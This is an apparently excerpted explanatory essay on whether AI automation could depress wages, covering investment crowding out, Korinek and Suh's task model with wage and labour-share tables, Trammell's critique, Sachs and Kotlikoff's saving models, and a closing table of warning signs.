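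Official statistics can't settle the disagreement. The San Francisco Fed (2026) notes that data centres are still only about 1% of private business investment in buildings, equipment and software. But most of the money goes on computers and software, and the statistics don't show how much of that is for AI. The Richmond Fed reports some evidence of an effect similar to crowding out.

Krugman's comparison over time is suggestive, but offices had other problems after the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to fight inflation before the AI boom grew to its present size. Goldman's estimate dates from August 2026, and Krugman wrote in October about a further sharp rise in long-term rates. Some crowding out is likely, but there is no good evidence that AI investment displaces other investment dollar for dollar.

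### Automation that outruns investment

Even if capital doesn't leave workers, wages can fall because it grows more slowly than the AI workforce. Barnett notes that the world's computing capacity routinely doubles within a few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. Suppose AI makes the effective workforce ten times as large, labour has a weight of 60% in a Cobb-Douglas economy, and the stock of other equipment doesn't change. The wage then falls by 60%. It recovers completely if equipment also grows tenfold, but people may have years of very low pay first.

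Korinek and Suh (2024) analyse this race between automation and capital in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and automation gradually moves up the ranking. In any automated task, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. The tasks are gross complements, so doing too little of some tasks limits the output of the whole economy.

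If machines can do 90% of tasks, labour is scarce only while there are more than nine units of capital per worker. With less capital, the remaining tasks don't occupy every worker, so some have to compete with machines, and all workers' pay falls to what one unit of capital earns. At 99% automation, labour stays scarce only with more than 99 units of capital per worker, and at 100% no amount of capital is enough.

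Korinek and Suh choose their starting values to match a labour share of about 66%. Their formulas then give these results:

| Tasks automated | Capital per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 75% | 4.6 | 0.92 | 34% |
| 90% | 4.6 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 90% | 46 | 6.56 | 36% |
| 100% | 46 | 0.50 | 2% |

If machines take over 90% of tasks while capital stays the same, the wage falls by 64%. With ten times as much capital and the same level of automation, the wage is more than four times its starting level, because the few tasks left to people have become very valuable. When machines take over those tasks too, the wage drops back to 0.50.

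The simulations follow four possible paths, two of them based on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before the last tasks are automated.
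- If they can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail of difficult ones remains, wages collapse early and begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

Automation can be surprisingly fast without hurting wages, as long as it never finishes. With the same parameters, pay grows for ever if the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and it grows fastest if the fraction shrinks by 9% a year. At 12%, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so the labour share falls towards zero while pay soars. (Korinek and Suh write that the labour share approaches one in this case, which must be a slip, since output outgrows wages.)

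These results assume that people save a lot when returns are high and that investors can move capital between tasks. If newly automated tasks need special equipment such as AI chips, Korinek and Suh find that pay falls at first while the chips replace people. It starts to rise again once firms have enough chips to do those tasks without people. The unusually high profits on chips then disappear as the supply grows.

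Fixed resources make it harder for investment to keep wages rising as automation spreads. In a version of the model where a scarce material earns 10% of output, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even if machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Investors eventually stop adding capital because its return is too low, but automation continues. A small resource share is therefore less reassuring than the simple crowding calculation suggests, at least if no other technology improves.

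Faster research could raise wages again by increasing productivity. After full automation, the wage in this model equals the economy's overall productivity, so a nearly threefold rise in productivity would undo the fall from 1.40 to 0.50. Korinek and Suh show that if machines also do enough of the research, output and wages both grow explosively. They consider both this effect and the drag from scarce resources plausible, but don't model them together.

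A government could also slow automation or reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. In the 20-year scenario, slowing automation from about the fourteenth year keeps wages growing exponentially. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it forgoes almost all the output that full automation would have produced.

### How far would the wage fall?

Trammell argues that the wage Korinek and Suh arrive at is arbitrary. By his account, they fit a production function to today's economy, then make capital and labour perfect substitutes while holding the function's other parameter fixed. He says they could just as well have held a different combination of the two parameters fixed, which would have given a different final wage. He reports that he confirmed this in discussion with Korinek.

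The same problem affects the figures in the table. They are based on the assumptions that machines already do 61% of tasks and that one unit of capital replaces one worker. But today's output, capital and pay would be exactly the same if machines did 40% of tasks and it took about 5.4 units of capital to replace one worker. In that case, the wage after full automation would be 1.17 instead of 0.50, a fall of 17% from today's level rather than 64%.

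The prediction that wages fall is less arbitrary than the predicted size of the fall. In the task model, the final wage is always below today's if replacing a worker takes the same number of machines in every task, overall productivity doesn't improve, and firms already save money by using machines. Trammell's objection is therefore a good reason to ignore the 64% figure, but it doesn't show that wages wouldn't fall.

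### When lower pay reduces saving

Investment can also fall behind because workers have less to save. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, describe an economy in which young people do unskilled work and older people own the machines and have the skills to run them. The young save half their pay and invest it in machines and in their own training. They live on the proceeds in old age and leave no inheritance.

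Machines then unexpectedly become ten times as productive. Because they are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers, young people's pay drops from 5.10 to 2.53. With lower pay, the young can invest only half as much, so the next generation has fewer machines and less training. Starting pay falls to 2.03 for that generation and stays at that level.

| | Before | When machines improve | In the long run |
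|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers' pay | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Total output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |

Output eventually rises 25%, while young workers' pay falls 60%. The generation that already owned machines and skills when the change came is better off, but every later generation is worse off over its lifetime. If the government takes roughly a fifth of the first generation's machines and pays the income from them to the young, every generation gains.

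Better machines lower unskilled pay only if they replace unskilled workers easily enough. Suppose skilled workers earn 40% of income, and the elasticity of substitution between them and the combined work of machines and unskilled workers is 1. Unskilled pay then falls only if the elasticity between machines and unskilled workers exceeds 2.5.

The model in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) has no separate skilled workers, but a fall in saving does similar harm. If capital gets 40% of the income from ordinary production, better robots make later generations worse off unless young people save more than two thirds of their pay, which hardly anyone does. But the paper also finds that in some cases a large improvement in robots helps people in the long run, although a small one hurts them.

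This argument depends on young workers' pay financing all investment. In reality, companies reinvest profits and wealthy people leave estates, and in Allen's account of industrial Britain, owners' savings eventually raised wages. Sachs and colleagues accept that the effect would probably be minor if a single household that lived for ever received both wages and profits. Falling wages are therefore likely to reduce investment only if the people who receive the profits spend most of them.

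### Conditions and warning signs

The next table lists the conditions for a collapse and what economists could look for in the data.

| Condition | Effect on the labour share | Effect on the wage | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines multiply while land, energy or materials stay scarce, and technology stops making up for it | falls towards zero | keeps falling, possibly below subsistence | rents and energy prices outpace pay, and resource owners' share of income rises |
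| Machines that work alone improve much faster than the tools people use | falls towards zero | falls as those machines improve, however much capital there is | returns on capital rise while equipment per worker shrinks |
| Automation temporarily outruns investment | falls, then may partly recover | falls, then recovers as capital catches up | pay falls in many occupations at once during an investment boom |
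| Machines take over the last tasks, and overall productivity stands still | falls towards zero as capital grows | drops to the cost of the capital that replaces a worker, and stays there | pay for the last human tasks soars and then suddenly drops |
| Workers' pay finances most investment, and owners spend their profits | falls | falls further with each generation | young people save less, and total investment falls despite high returns |
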